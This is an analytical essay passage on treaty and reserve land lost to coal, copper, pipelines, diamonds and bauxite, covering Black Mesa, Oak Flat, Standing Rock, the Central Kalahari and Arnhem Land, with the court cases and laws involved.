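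In practice Navajo families continued to occupy almost all of the shared land. The Hopi went back to court to get their half, and in 1974 Congress ordered the surface divided. A judge fixed the line in 1977, with about 900,000 acres on each side, and people living on the other tribe's side had to move. About 100 Hopi and more than 10,000 Navajos moved. Many of the Navajos were sheep herders who spoke little English and had never paid a mortgage or a utility bill, and many who moved to towns soon lost their new houses. The government also bought land for a new settlement, but part of it lay along the Puerco, downstream from the Church Rock spill. Some families refused to leave, and in 1996 Congress approved an agreement that let them stay on 75-year leases from the Hopi.

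### Did coal cause the partition?

Many Navajos believe that Congress removed them to make way for coal mining, and there is some evidence for this. Oil and mining companies were interested in the rectangle by the 1950s, but no company could safely lease land there until a court decided who owned it. That helps explain why Congress allowed the lawsuit in 1958 after decades of leaving the dispute alone. Boyden, who argued the Hopi case and lobbied for the partition, had worked for Peabody. The journalist Mark Panitch reported in the *Washington Post* in 1974 that the Hopi council's public relations firm also represented a group of electricity companies and had helped present the dispute to the press as a range war.

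But the Hopi claim was much older than the coal leases. Hopi leaders had complained about Navajo herds since the nineteenth century, and officials had wanted the 1882 reservation partly to protect Hopi land from Navajo settlement. The Hopi also claimed the western Navajo reservation, around Tuba City, which had no comparable mine. In 1966 the government froze most development on about 1.5 million acres there, and the restrictions lasted some forty years. If the Hopi had wanted only the coal money, they would have had little reason to fight so long for that land.

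The terms of the partition are even harder to reconcile with a plan to obtain coal. Peabody had signed its leases with both tribes eight years earlier. The 1974 Act divided only the surface and left the minerals in joint ownership, with the income split equally, so the company gained no new coal. The new boundary left the mine on the Navajo side, while most of the families who had to move lived on the Hopi side. Mining forced some Navajo families off the lease area separately from the partition. Coal companies might have hoped that emptying the Hopi side would make it easier to mine later, but they would still have needed leases from both tribes.

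The prospect of mineral income probably brought the ownership dispute to court sooner and helped pay for the lawyers, but this evidence does not show that coal caused the partition. The court's 1962 ruling had given the Hopi a half share of land that Navajo families occupied, and the Hopi would have wanted to use it even if the mine had never opened.

### The price of Navajo coal

The 1964 lease allowed the Interior Secretary to set a reasonable new royalty after twenty years. In June 1984 a Bureau of Indian Affairs official raised the rate to 20%. Peabody appealed, and by the following summer the department was preparing to reject the appeal. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel then met privately with a Peabody lobbyist who was his friend. Hodel signed a memorandum that Peabody had drafted. It told the official handling the appeal to delay his decision and encourage the two sides to negotiate.

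The Navajo did not know about the meeting or that the department had been about to rule in their favour. They needed the income, and in 1985 they agreed to 12.5%, the minimum rate Congress had set for federal coal. Hodel approved the new terms in 1987. After the Navajo learned what had happened, they sued the United States for $600 million. The trial judge thought that Hodel had violated basic duties of loyalty and candour to them, but found no law that entitled the tribe to damages.

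The U.S. Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three in *United States v. Navajo Nation* (2003). To win money for a breach of trust, a tribe must point to a statute or regulation that imposes a specific duty on the government, and the breach of that duty must call for damages. The 1938 law on mineral leases required the Secretary to approve the tribe's lease, but it did not require him to obtain a fair price or to stay neutral between the tribe and the company. The majority reasoned that Congress had meant to let tribes negotiate their own leases. Justice David Souter dissented, arguing that the power to approve leases was meant to protect the tribe, so it must include some duty to consider the tribe's interests.

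The Navajo tried again under other statutes, including a 1950 law on developing the Navajo and Hopi reservations and the 1977 law on surface mining. A lower court accepted their argument, but in 2009 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected it and ended the case. The Osage could persuade a judge to order a company off their minerals because it had no lease, but the Navajo had signed a lease with their trustee's approval and could not make the trustee pay for its part in setting the price.

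## Do present-day laws stop a mine or pipeline on land that was promised or protected?

When the Interior Department approved the Black Mesa coal leases, Congress had not yet passed most of the laws that tribes now use against mines and pipelines. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. The National Historic Preservation Act requires agencies to consult tribes about damage to historic places, and the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 limits how far the government may burden religious practice. Tribes and their allies have used all three laws, along with old treaties, to challenge a copper mine at Oak Flat in Arizona and the Dakota Access oil pipeline in North Dakota. Both sites were on federal land outside any reservation, so the tribes could not simply refuse permission.

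### What protected Oak Flat

Oak Flat is an area of oak groves and springs about 60 miles east of Phoenix. Western Apaches have worshipped there for centuries. Girls come of age there in the Sunrise Ceremony, gathering plants and wearing white clay from the site. The Apaches say the ceremony cannot take place anywhere else.

The Apaches' treaty claim to Oak Flat is weaker than the Sioux claim to the Black Hills. Justice Neil Gorsuch (2025) recounts in *Apache Stronghold v. United States* that the United States promised in 1852 to settle the boundaries of Apache territory "at its earliest convenience" but never did. After decades of war, it forced the Apaches onto reservations that did not include Oak Flat. Apache Stronghold, a nonprofit group, argued that the treaty still obliged the government to protect the land for the Apaches. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of the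 West, rejected this argument in 2024 because Congress had since ordered the government to give the land away, which overrode any duty under the treaty. *Lone Wolf* had established in 1903 that Congress could override a treaty with a tribe.

The other protection was a ban on new mining claims. President Dwight Eisenhower's administration imposed it in 1955 on 760 acres around a campground, and President Richard Nixon's administration renewed it in 1971. The ban was meant to protect a recreation site and gave the Apaches no rights. It also covered less than a third of the land the mining company eventually received.

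In 1995 prospectors found copper thousands of feet below Oak Flat. The mining companies BHP and Rio Tinto formed a joint venture, Resolution Copper, and lobbied Congress for the land. Rio Tinto also blew up ancient Aboriginal rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Australia in 2020. At least 12 bills to transfer the land at Oak Flat failed in Congress. In 2014 supporters led by Senator John McCain added the transfer to a 698-page defence bill that Congress could hardly refuse to pass.

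The timing suggests that the mining ban ended because of the copper, since there had been little pressure to lift it for forty years. But the Apaches had lost the land in the nineteenth century, so this deposit cannot explain that loss, although miners were already digging for silver nearby by the 1870s.

### The exchange and the appraisal

The 2014 Act required the Forest Service to give Resolution Copper 2,422 acres in return for more than 5,000 acres of equal appraised value elsewhere. The government first had to consult the affected tribes and publish an environmental study. It then had to hand over the land within 60 days, regardless of the study's findings.

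Appraisers treated the land as two parcels. The Ninth Circuit described their figures in *Arizona Mining Reform Coalition v. United States Forest Service* (2026). Judge Milan Smith wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented in part.

| | Parcel with the company's mining claims | Parcel closed to mining |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | About 35 billion pounds | About 5 billion pounds |
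| Company's mining claims | 148 | None |
| Use that the appraisers assumed | Surface land to support a mine | Mining |
| Appraised value | About $2 million | $22 million, including $17.5 million for minerals |

The appraisers therefore gave no value to seven-eighths of the copper. At the rate per pound they used for the closed parcel, that copper would have added roughly $120 million. This figure is only an illustration, since copper may cost more to reach in one place than in another. Opponents often cite $150 billion, which appears to be the market price of all the metal before mining costs are subtracted.

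The majority accepted the appraisal because of the Mining Law of 1872. Under that law, someone who finds minerals on open federal land and stakes a claim gets the exclusive right to mine them, without paying the government for them. Smith reasoned that the company would otherwise have to buy copper it already had the right to mine. The 2014 Act also provided that nothing in it should impair the company's claims.

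Rawlinson answered that a claim is only a right to use the government's land for mining, under the government's rules. A private owner selling the land would expect the price to reflect the buyer's planned mine. The exchange also freed the company from Forest Service regulation on the land, which made its rights more valuable. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit had blocked an exchange because the appraisal ignored the buyer's plan for a landfill. The majority thought her reading would eliminate claims that Congress had chosen to preserve.

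A higher appraisal would have made the exchange more expensive for Resolution Copper, but the extra value would have gone to the United States, which owned the land. The Apaches would have gained only a delay while the land was reappraised.

### The religious freedom case

The company plans to remove the ore from below and let the ground collapse. The government's first environmental study, in January 2021, predicted a crater between 800 and 1,115 feet deep and about 1.8 miles across. It also acknowledged that other mining methods were technically possible but would leave much of the copper in the ground. A later version estimated that about 80% would be left behind.

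Apache Stronghold sued under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act. Under that law, if a federal action places a "substantial burden" on someone's religious practice, the government must show that it has a compelling reason and that no less restrictive method would work. The government did not dispute that the Apaches' beliefs were sincere, so the deciding question was whether destroying the site counted as a substantial burden.

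In 2024 a panel of 11 Ninth Circuit judges held that preventing a religious practice normally counts as a substantial burden on religion. But six of the 11 made an exception for cases where the government is disposing of its own land, relying on *Lyng*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision that had allowed a forest road near sacred sites in California. Under their rule, the Apaches had to show that the government was coercing them to act against their beliefs or discriminating against them. Judge Daniel Collins wrote that the Apache group was in effect asking for ownership of a large piece of public property, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Divided 9th Circuit rejects Apache religious challenge to copper mine* (2024).

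The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal on 27 May 2025. Gorsuch, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, called this a grave mistake. He pointed out that the 1993 Act applies to all federal law and has no exception for land, and that the road in *Lyng* would not have destroyed the sacred sites. He also thought Congress might limit what the government does with its own property, since the Endangered Species Act had once stopped a nearly completed federal dam to save a small fish.

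Collins reasonably worried about where such claims would end, since many people hold federal land sacred and the government has to be able to manage it. But even after a finding of substantial burden on the Apaches, the government could have gone ahead by proving that it needed the copper badly enough and had no less harmful way to get it. Because of the exception, it did not have to prove either.

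### The transfer

The Forest Service had withdrawn its first study in March 2021 to consult the tribes further, and it did not publish the final version until June 2025. Publication restarted the 60-day period. In August the Ninth Circuit paused the transfer, a day before it could have gone ahead, to consider appeals from three groups of plaintiffs, two of which had first sued in 2021.

The panel ruled against all the plaintiffs on 13 March 2026. A 2025 Supreme Court decision had told judges to defer to agencies on how much detail an environmental study needs, and the panel applied it to complaints about groundwater, mine waste and alternative methods. The San Carlos Apache Tribe also argued that the government had reopened consultation in 2021 and never completed it. The judges answered that the law requires a fair process, which they thought two decades of meetings and letters had provided,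 and does not guarantee any result. The government had told a federal historic preservation council that it would have little say over the mining once the land was private.

The deed is dated the day of the ruling, according to an exhibit list filed by the Arizona Mining Reform Coalition, one of the plaintiffs. The Forest Service completed the exchange on 16 March. Three days later the Supreme Court rejected an emergency appeal, Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Denies Bid to Stop Copper Mine Land Transfer* (2026) reports.

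On 29 September the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the Oak Flat cases. Eleven of its judges criticised the refusal and urged the Supreme Court to intervene (Rickert, *Eleven Ninth Circuit Judges Urge Supreme Court to Protect Oak Flat*, 2026). Chief Judge Mary Murguia wrote that the court had missed a second chance to correct "our tragic error" (quoted in Center for Biological Diversity, *Appeals Court Declines to Reconsider Oak Flat Land Transfer*, 2026).

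These rulings concerned whether to block the transfer while the lawsuits continued, so the underlying cases are still open. *Apache Tribe Continues Battle Against Oak Flat Mine Project* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the San Carlos Apache Tribe filed another complaint around the start of December. Rio Tinto has started a $500 million drilling programme in parts of the deposit it could not reach before, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *US appeals court declines to revisit Oak Flat land transfer*. The mine is still years from opening.

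A bill in Congress would repeal the exchange, but its 32 co-sponsors are all Democrats. Repeal has also become harder because a private company now owns the land, and Congress would probably owe it just compensation for taking the land back. Congress did not owe the Apaches compensation for ending the mining ban.

### The case for the mine

The U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) expects the mine to create about 1,450 jobs paying a total of $149 million a year. It also projects $80 million to $120 million a year in state and local taxes and $200 million for the federal government. Several nearby mining towns supported the exchange in court. The mine could supply more than a quarter of American copper demand, according to Shanghai Metals Market. The United States imports 45% of the copper it needs, and Cronkite News attributes much of the recent growth in imports to data centres and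 AI.

Opponents reply that American ore often goes abroad for smelting and that a Chinese state company owns nearly 15% of Rio Tinto. These are good reasons to doubt that the mine would make the country self-sufficient in copper, but they do not show that the country needs less of it.

Supporters also argue that the land belonged to the public and that Congress was entitled to decide what to do with it. Smith acknowledged "grave harms to Native religious practice" but concluded that Congress had made its choice. This argument is weaker because every separate bill for the exchange had failed, and it is not clear that the exchange would have passed if it had not been attached to the defence budget.

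### The Oahe Dam

The Standing Rock Sioux lost land to a federal project long before anyone planned the Dakota Access Pipeline. In 1944 Congress authorised a series of dams on the Missouri River for flood control, electricity and shipping. The Army Corps of Engineers started building the Oahe Dam in South Dakota in 1948, before settling terms with the tribes upstream. When the Corps tried to condemn Standing Rock land in court, a federal judge ruled in 1958 that Congress had not clearly authorised it to take land protected by treaty, but Congress gave it that authority within months.

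The reservoir, Lake Oahe, flooded about 56,000 acres of the Standing Rock reservation, including much of its timber and best farmland, and forced many families to move. The neighbouring Cheyenne River Sioux lost more than 100,000 acres. Congress paid Standing Rock about $12 million, and in 1992 it added a fund of $90.6 million because the first payment had been inadequate. The government wanted the valley because it was a good place to store water, and nobody had found minerals there.

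### A pipeline under the lake

The Dakota Access Pipeline also needed the land only as a route. It carries oil 1,174 miles from the Bakken field in western North Dakota to Illinois. Just upstream of the reservation, it passes under Lake Oahe, the tribe's only source of drinking water. The government owns the shore because of the dam, so the pipeline company needed the Corps to grant it an easement, a right to cross the land.

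The treaty of 1851 recognised the land west of the river at the crossing as Sioux territory. The crossing lies just outside the smaller Great Sioux Reservation of 1868, of which Standing Rock is a remnant. In its lawsuits, the tribe relies on the treaties mainly to protect its water and its hunting and fishing, and it has not asked a court to return this land.

An early version of the route crossed the river north of Bismarck, the state capital. The Corps rejected it partly because it was longer and ran close to the city's water wells. Standing Rock objected that the new route put its water at risk instead. A pipeline can be rerouted, unlike a mine, which has to be where the ore is. The company could have moved the crossing fairly cheaply at this stage, but doing so would have cost much more once it had built the $3.8 billion pipeline.

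The tribe sued in July 2016. Judge James Boasberg refused to stop construction that September, finding that the Corps had probably consulted the tribe adequately about historic sites. Thousands of people camped near the crossing for months. In December the Army declined to grant the easement and said it would look at other routes. President Donald Trump reversed course in January 2017, and oil was flowing by June. In 2026 the federal government paid North Dakota $27.8 million to settle a claim that it had failed to control the protesters, according to Law360's *North Dakota, DOJ Settle DAPL Case For Verdict Amount*.

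Two weeks after the pipeline opened, Boasberg ruled that the Corps had not properly considered how a spill would affect the tribe's hunting and fishing rights. In March 2020 he ordered a full environmental study, and that July he cancelled the easement and told the company to empty the pipeline. An appeals court agreed in 2021 that the easement was invalid, but it overturned the shutdown because Boasberg had not made the findings needed for such an order. The tribe asked again for a shutdown, and he refused because it had not shown that a serious spill was likely enough. The Corps could have treated the pipeline as an illegal encroachment on federal land, but it allowed it to keep operating.

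The pipeline therefore ran without a valid easement for almost six years. The Corps granted a new one on 21 May 2026, with extra requirements for detecting leaks and monitoring groundwater, according to Colorado Politics' *A decade after Standing Rock protests, Dakota Access oil pipeline segment gets* (2026). The easement lasts 25 years and allows nearly twice the flow the government originally authorised, according to Owens's *Standing Rock Tribe Seeks To Halt DAPL Over Spill Risks* (2026).

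The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe sued in 2024 to close the Dakota Access Pipeline while the study continued, but a judge dismissed the case as premature. Truthout's *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe Files New Lawsuit to Shut Down Dakota Access* reports that the tribe filed a new suit in October 2026 challenging the easement and the company's spill response plans. The pipeline carries about 4% of American oil production. Its operator says it is among the safest in the world and runs at least 95 feet below the riverbed.

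### What each legal tool achieved

| Legal tool | Oak Flat | Dakota Access |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty claim | No effect, because Congress could override the treaty | Helped force the Corps to redo its analysis |
| Religious freedom | Lost | Lost in 2017, in a claim by the Cheyenne River Sioux |
| Environmental review | Delay, but no power to refuse the exchange | Cancelled the easement and led to new safety conditions |
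| Consultation | Four more years of delay and, by the company's account, some design changes | No stop |

Environmental review helps a tribe most when no work can start until the review ends. The Apaches won less in court than Standing Rock did, but they gained more from delay. Oak Flat stayed intact while the government revised its study and judges considered the lawsuits, so families could hold more ceremonies there. At Lake Oahe, the company had already built the pipeline and kept operating it during the years of review.

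The longest delay at Oak Flat came from a political decision rather than a court order. A new administration withdrew the environmental study in 2021, which the 60-day deadline for transferring the land did not prevent. The decision to withhold the Dakota Access pipeline easement in December 2016 was also political, and it lasted only until the next president took office. Sympathetic administrations can use these laws to justify a delay, but the laws rarely force other administrations to stop a project.

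Consultation is the weakest of these tools because an agency can listen to a tribe's objections and still approve the project. In 2025 seven Michigan tribes walked out of talks with the Corps over a tunnel for another oil pipeline, Line 5. The Corps later approved the tunnel while acknowledging that it would permanently damage wetlands and cultural resources, according to Grist's *US Army Corps approves a pipeline project it knows harms Indigenous lands*. Construction still cannot begin, but only because of separate legal and regulatory obstacles at the state level.

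## Did the same thing happen in Botswana and Australia?

The San of the Kalahari and the Aboriginal peoples of Australia never had treaties like those of the Sioux or the Navajo. Colonial governments set land aside for them by proclamation, much as American presidents made reservations by executive order, and companies later found minerals on some of it. It is doubtful that the San in Botswana lost their homes because of diamonds, but one Aboriginal people in Australia clearly lost part of its reserve because of bauxite. The protest that followed led to a law that lets Aboriginal landowners in the Northern Territory refuse most new mines.

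### The Central Kalahari removals

In 1961, five years before Botswana became independent, British officials created the Central Kalahari Game Reserve on about 20,000 square miles of desert. George Silberbauer, who had surveyed the San (also called Basarwa or Bushmen) for the colonial government, recommended it as a place where they and some of their Bakgalagadi neighbours could keep hunting and gathering. Justice Unity Dow recounts in the High Court of Botswana's *Roy Sesana and Others v The Attorney General* that officials called it a game reserve because they feared that a reserve for people would look like apartheid, then in force in neighbouring South Africa. In doing so, they unintentionally brought the land under a law that banned hunting and livestock, although officials ignored the ban. Rules of 1963 let the San enter without the permit that everyone else needed, but nobody gave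 them title to the land.

The central desert has no permanent surface water, and the San used to spend the dry season in small, scattered groups. In 1969 an anthropologist installed a borehole pump at Xade, in the west of the reserve. Within 15 years the settlement grew from one extended family to more than 1,000 people, who raised crops and goats and hunted on horseback. James Suzman, an anthropologist who had worked there, describes this change in *A future beyond Survival?* (Mail & Guardian, 2002). The government came to see the San as part of the reserve's problems.

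Prospectors had been looking for diamonds at Gope, near the reserve's eastern edge, since 1981. In 1985 the government sent a mission to study conflicts in the reserve. The next year it decided to freeze development there, stop delivering water, and encourage the residents to leave without forcing them. But it kept delivering water for the 11 years it took to prepare new settlements.

In 1997 the government moved most of the residents to two new villages outside the reserve, New Xade and Kaudwane, which had schools and clinics. The reserve's population fell from 1,400 in 1996 to 445 in 1999, according to Sapignoli and Hitchcock's *A Chronology of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve*. Officials promised to keep serving those who stayed, and two officials wrote to a newspaper that services would continue "for so long as there shall be a human soul" in the reserve.

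The government cut off the services at the end of January 2002. Officials arrived with 29 large trucks and seven smaller vehicles, took down huts, emptied the water tanks, and sealed the borehole at Mothomelo that supplied the other settlements. The wildlife department cancelled the residents' hunting licences. According to the judgment, the trucks took away 355 people. In September 2005 armed police and wildlife officers told the people still in the reserve to leave. They also arrested many of a group of 28 who were trying to bring food and water to their relatives. That November a San woman named Qoroxloo Duxee was found dead in the reserve. Sapignoli and Hitchcock report that an autopsy attributed her death to dehydration, starvation and shock.

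### The residents' victories in court

Roy Sesana, a San leader, and 242 others had sued in February 2002. The trial took about 130 days and became the longest and most expensive in Botswana's history. In December 2006 two of the three judges ruled that the residents had lawfully possessed their land and that the government had removed them without their consent. The court also ruled that the government could not require them to get permits to go home, but that it did not have to restore the water and food deliveries. Justice Mpaphi Phumaphi, who was in the majority, wrote that stopping food rations and hunting licences at the same time amounted to condemning the remaining residents to death by starvation, the Los Angeles Times (2006) reported.

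The government still had other ways to keep people out. It turned away people who had not been part of the original lawsuit and opposed residents' request to use the Mothomelo borehole at their own expense. It denied using water to stop them from returning, according to the legal scholar Bonolo Ramadi Dinokopila. In January 2011 the Court of Appeal ruled that lawful occupiers could use a borehole for domestic purposes without a special water right, according to the Global Health and Human Rights Database. The judges also held that the government had subjected the residents to degrading treatment and that the right to live in the reserve extended beyond the 189 applicants in the first case, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. About 500 people lived in the reserve by 2012.

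*Days of Basarwa in CKGR numbered* (Charles, 2022) reports that a constitutional amendment repealed a key clause supporting the residents' claim less than a week before the 2006 judgment, without the judges knowing. Courts later barred the family of Pitseng Gaoberekwe, who died in December 2021, from burying him on his ancestral land in the reserve. His body lay in a mortuary for almost three years.

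Duma Boko, one of the lawyers who had represented Sesana's group, became president of Botswana in November 2024. His government buried Gaoberekwe in the reserve that December, and Boko used the occasion to criticise the barriers that had kept the family waiting, according to Botswana Daily News' *Gaoberekwe burial charts new path* (2024). He also promised to restore the San's rights, allAfrica reported. To do so, the government will have to settle how people can hunt and raise animals in a wildlife reserve, which Charles described as unresolved at the time of the burial.

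### Were diamonds the reason?

Survival International, a London-based group that campaigns for tribal peoples, blamed diamonds for the removals. It says officials told the San to leave soon after diamonds were discovered at Gope. Its best evidence is a remark it attributes to the minister of minerals. According to a Survival statement in Scoop's *Botswana* (2014), he told a local newspaper in 2000 that the relocation was "to pave way for a proposed Gope Diamond Mine". President Festus Mogae said in 2002 that there was no plan to mine in the reserve, but a mine opened at Gope in 2014. Survival International's *'Bushmen aren't forever' as Kalahari diamonds go on sale* (2015) argues that a government willing to allow a mine could hardly have removed people to protect wildlife.

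The government said it wanted to protect the animals and bring the San closer to schools and clinics. Some scholars who knew the San well also doubted that diamonds were the reason. Solway (2009), in *Human Rights and NGO ‘Wrongs’*, pointed out that a mine would take up only a few square kilometres, and the constitution already let the government take land for public purposes if it paid compensation. Botswana was also moving other minorities into larger villages under a wider programme, which suggests that the San might have had to move even without a diamond find. A reviewer for Peaceful Societies considers her too forgiving of the government and cites a 2005 speech in which Mogae promised to develop diamonds for the whole country's benefit. But Mogae could have wanted to mine diamonds and still have moved the San for other reasons.

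Suzman noted that Global Witness, a group that monitors the diamond trade, also saw no connection. He thought Survival's campaign had made the removals more likely. Local organisations had been negotiating a plan that would have let the residents stay, but the government abandoned it in September 2001, after Survival's attacks strengthened officials who opposed any compromise. Survival's director, Stephen Corry, replied that there was no evidence the talks were achieving anything.

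The 2006 judgment settled less about the role of diamonds than De Beers, which had explored Gope, suggested. The jewellery trade magazine JCK reported that the judges had unanimously ruled out diamonds as a factor, and De Beers welcomed this. But the residents' lawyer had told the court that diamonds were not part of their case, and Sesana, who kept making the diamond claim to the press, never testified. The judges visited Gope in 2005 and found an abandoned site, and Justice Maruping Dibotelo accepted uncontested evidence that the deposit was uneconomic. Justice Dow criticised Sesana for arguing one case in public and another in court, but noted that she was not there to judge the one he had made to the press.

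The timing partly supports each side. The government decided to relocate the residents five years after exploration began, but also after the growth of Xade had raised concerns about wildlife. The company test-mined at Gope in 1997, the year of the first removals. By 2000 it doubted that a mine would be profitable, and applied for a licence to keep its rights to the deposit. Diamonds are therefore a more plausible motive for the removals of 1997 than for the harsher ones of 2002.

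The geography fits the diamond explanation less well. Only three of the 355 people removed by truck in 2002 came from Gope, and the largest settlement the government emptied in 1997 was on the opposite side of the reserve. Many of Gope's residents had moved there because the exploration camp had water. Survival answers that mining companies held concessions across much of the reserve, so the government might have wanted the whole area clear. That is possible, but it is a weaker argument than one based on a known deposit.

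Gope turned out to be a poor mine. Gem Diamonds bought the rights from De Beers in 2007 for a reported $34 million and renamed the site Ghaghoo. It spent more than $85 million on development and closed the mine in February 2017, less than three years after opening it. Miningmx's *GEM finally rids itself of Ghaghoo as Botswana firm buys mothballed mine* mentions difficult ground conditions. Survival had called it a $4.9 billion mine, but Gem agreed to sell it for $5.4 million, according to *Gem Diamonds exits Botswana with $5.4m Ghaghoo mine sale*. The sale evidently fell through, because Gem still owned the mine years later and was considering closing it permanently, according to Mmegi's *Ghaghoo Mine faces final closure*.

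Officials may have been interested in the diamonds even though the mine failed, since they may have expected a better one. The reserve's mineral prospects may also have made them keener to empty it. But wildlife and resettlement policy explain more of what they did, including why they cleared settlements so far from Gope. The San case is therefore a poor example of a government breaking a guarantee because of a resource find, though campaigners have often presented it as one.

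### Bauxite in Arnhem Land

Arnhem Land, in the far north of Australia, became an Aboriginal reserve in 1931. It is remote, and an attempt to raise cattle there early in the century had failed, so outsiders showed little interest in it until geologists found bauxite, the ore of aluminium, on the Gove Peninsula in the 1950s. In March 1963 the federal government announced that it would remove more than 100 square miles from the reserve for mining.

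The Yolngu, the Aboriginal people of the area, learned of this after the government had decided. That August, they sent Parliament petitions in English and their own language, mounted on painted bark. They objected that nobody had asked them, that they hunted and gathered on the land, and that it contained sacred places. A parliamentary committee heard their evidence and recommended compensation and protection for the sacred places, but not stopping the mine. In 1968 the government allowed a company called Nabalco to mine the land without the traditional owners' consent, as The Nightly's *High Court dismisses Commonwealth appeal against Gumatj clan over bauxite mining* recounts.

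The Yolngu sued and lost in *Milirrpum v Nabalco* (1971). Justice Richard Blackburn of the Northern Territory Supreme Court found that they had an elaborate and stable system of law, though earlier judges had often denied that Aboriginal peoples had one. But he held that their relationship with the land was not ownership as English law understood it. He thought it more accurate to say that a clan belonged to its land than that the land belonged to the clan. He also held that Australian law did not recognise any communal title from before colonisation.

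Gove is a much clearer case than the Kalahari of a resource find causing a loss of reserved land. The reserve had stood for more than thirty years when the government took the part with the bauxite, giving mining as the reason. Most of the rest of Arnhem Land stayed reserved. Comparing land with and without minerals in this way was rarely possible in the United States, where farmers usually wanted both. In a place with few settlers, a mine could be the only serious threat to a reserve.

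### The veto and its exceptions

The defeat at Gove helped persuade the federal government to appoint a judge, Edward Woodward, to recommend how to recognise Aboriginal land rights. He argued in 1974 that such rights would not be real unless Aboriginal people could prevent mining on their land. Parliament adopted much of his plan in the Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act of 1976.

The Act turned the territory's Aboriginal reserves, including most of Arnhem Land, into freehold land that Aboriginal trusts own and cannot sell. The minerals generally remained government property, but a company cannot explore for them without the agreement of the local land council, which must follow the wishes of the traditional owners. The federal government can override a refusal by declaring that the national interest requires the project, although it does not appear to have done so. The consent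 requirement is a stronger protection than the three-fourths rule in the American treaties because the government has generally respected it. But like those treaties, it depends on a national legislature that could change the law.

Parliament wrote an exception to the veto into the Act for Ranger, a large uranium deposit that explorers had found on the western side of Arnhem Land in 1969. An official inquiry acknowledged in 1977 that the traditional owners opposed the mine but concluded that their opposition should not prevail. The land council signed an agreement the next year, under heavy pressure and with no power to stop the project. Ranger produced uranium until 2021. The existing lease at Gove also remained in force, so the people whose protest against the mine there had led to the veto could not use it to stop that mine.

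Where the veto did apply, it could stop a valuable project. The French company Areva wanted to mine Koongarra, another uranium deposit in the same region, discovered in 1970. Jeffrey Lee, the senior traditional owner, refused, and in 2013 the land became part of Kakadu National Park at his request. Public opposition to uranium mining near the park made it easier for the government to accept his decision. Still, the traditional owners at Ranger had also opposed uranium mining but had no veto, which suggests that the legal power to refuse made a difference.

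In 1987 Parliament narrowed the veto. Landowners must now decide whether to use it before exploration starts. If they allow exploration, they can negotiate the terms of a later mine but cannot refuse it. This protects companies from paying for exploration and then being refused permission to mine, but owners must decide before they know what is under the land or what a mine would damage.

### Juukan Gorge

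Most Aboriginal landowners elsewhere in Australia have no comparable veto. In 1992, in *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)*, the High Court of Australia rejected Blackburn's view of the law and recognised native title, meaning rights to land under Indigenous law and custom. Under the Native Title Act of 1993, native title holders and registered claimants usually have a right to negotiate over a proposed mine. If the two sides cannot agree after six months, a tribunal can decide, and it has very rarely refused a mine.

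The limits of this system became obvious at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia, the traditional country of the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura (PKKP) people. In 2013 a state minister used a 1972 heritage law to give Rio Tinto permission to destroy two rock shelters there. An excavation the following year found evidence that people had used one of the shelters for about 46,000 years. It also recovered a 4,000-year-old piece of plaited hair genetically linked to the PKKP. But the law had no procedure for reconsidering the permission in light of new evidence, and only the company, not the PKKP, could appeal.

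On 24 May 2020 Rio Tinto blew up the shelters to reach about eight million tonnes of iron ore. The company had considered three other pit designs that would have spared the shelters, but had not told the PKKP about them. In an earlier contract, the PKKP had also agreed not to oppose the company's applications, in return for payments and other benefits. So they had been consulted and had agreed, but on incomplete information and with little prospect of stopping the mine if they refused.

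A federal parliamentary inquiry sharply criticised Rio Tinto and found that state and federal laws had both failed to protect Aboriginal heritage. Its final report, *A Way Forward* (2021), called for a national law with minimum standards, including the informed consent of traditional owners. Rio Tinto's chief executive and two other senior executives had already lost their jobs over the destruction.

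Western Australia passed a new heritage law in December 2021. It required companies and landowners to negotiate with Aboriginal groups before damaging important sites, but a minister could still decide if the two sides failed to agree. The law took effect in July 2023. Farmers and other landowners fiercely opposed it because they feared delays and costs for routine work such as digging and fencing. Five weeks later, the state government announced that it would repeal the law. It brought back the 1972 law with amendments that let native title holders appeal and require companies to report important new information about a site. These changes address two of the faults exposed at Juukan Gorge, but the minister still decides whether a site can be damaged.

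Ordinary landowners brought down the new law, although a mining company had destroyed the shelters. This resembles the American experience, in which farmers' demand for land often threatened guarantees more widely than demand for minerals did. Protecting heritage across a whole state can be hard when the duties fall on many voters. The Northern Territory's veto places few burdens on other landowners because it applies to land that Aboriginal trusts already own.

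### Paying for Gove

In 2019 the late Yunupingu, a leader of the Gumatj clan of the Yolngu, claimed native title on the Gove Peninsula and compensation for federal actions there between 1911 and 1978, according to SBS's *High Court rules in favour of Gumatj in Commonwealth appeal*. The claims cover about 90 square miles, based on figures in the Australian Government Solicitor's *Commonwealth v Yunupingu [2025] HCA 6* (2025). They depend on a constitutional rule that the federal government may acquire property only on "just terms", which normally means paying for it.

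The government argued that the rule did not protect native title in the territories. It also argued that native title was inherently fragile because the Crown had always been able to end it by granting the land to someone else. On this view, a grant took nothing the holders had been entitled to keep. In March 2025 the High Court of Australia rejected the government's appeal in *Commonwealth of Australia v Yunupingu*. The court held that native title counts as property and that grants inconsistent with it could be acquisitions requiring just terms, as the law firm Mallesons' *The time has come* explains.

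The ruling made compensation possible for federal acts before 1975, when Australia first banned racial discrimination by statute. Fellows and Mills, in *‘Just terms’, native title and the territories*, warn that it exposes the federal government to significant liability for actions going back to the early 1900s. But the ruling covers only the federal government's land dealings, according to the Law Society Journal's *Native title older and deeper than the Constitution*, so it does not create the same liability for a state such as Western Australia.

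The Gumatj have not yet been awarded compensation. The case returned to the Federal Court to decide who should receive it and how much, including for cultural loss. Press reports have put the possible total at up to A$700 million. Other Yolngu groups also have interests in the peninsula, so deciding who held which rights could be as contentious as setting the amount.

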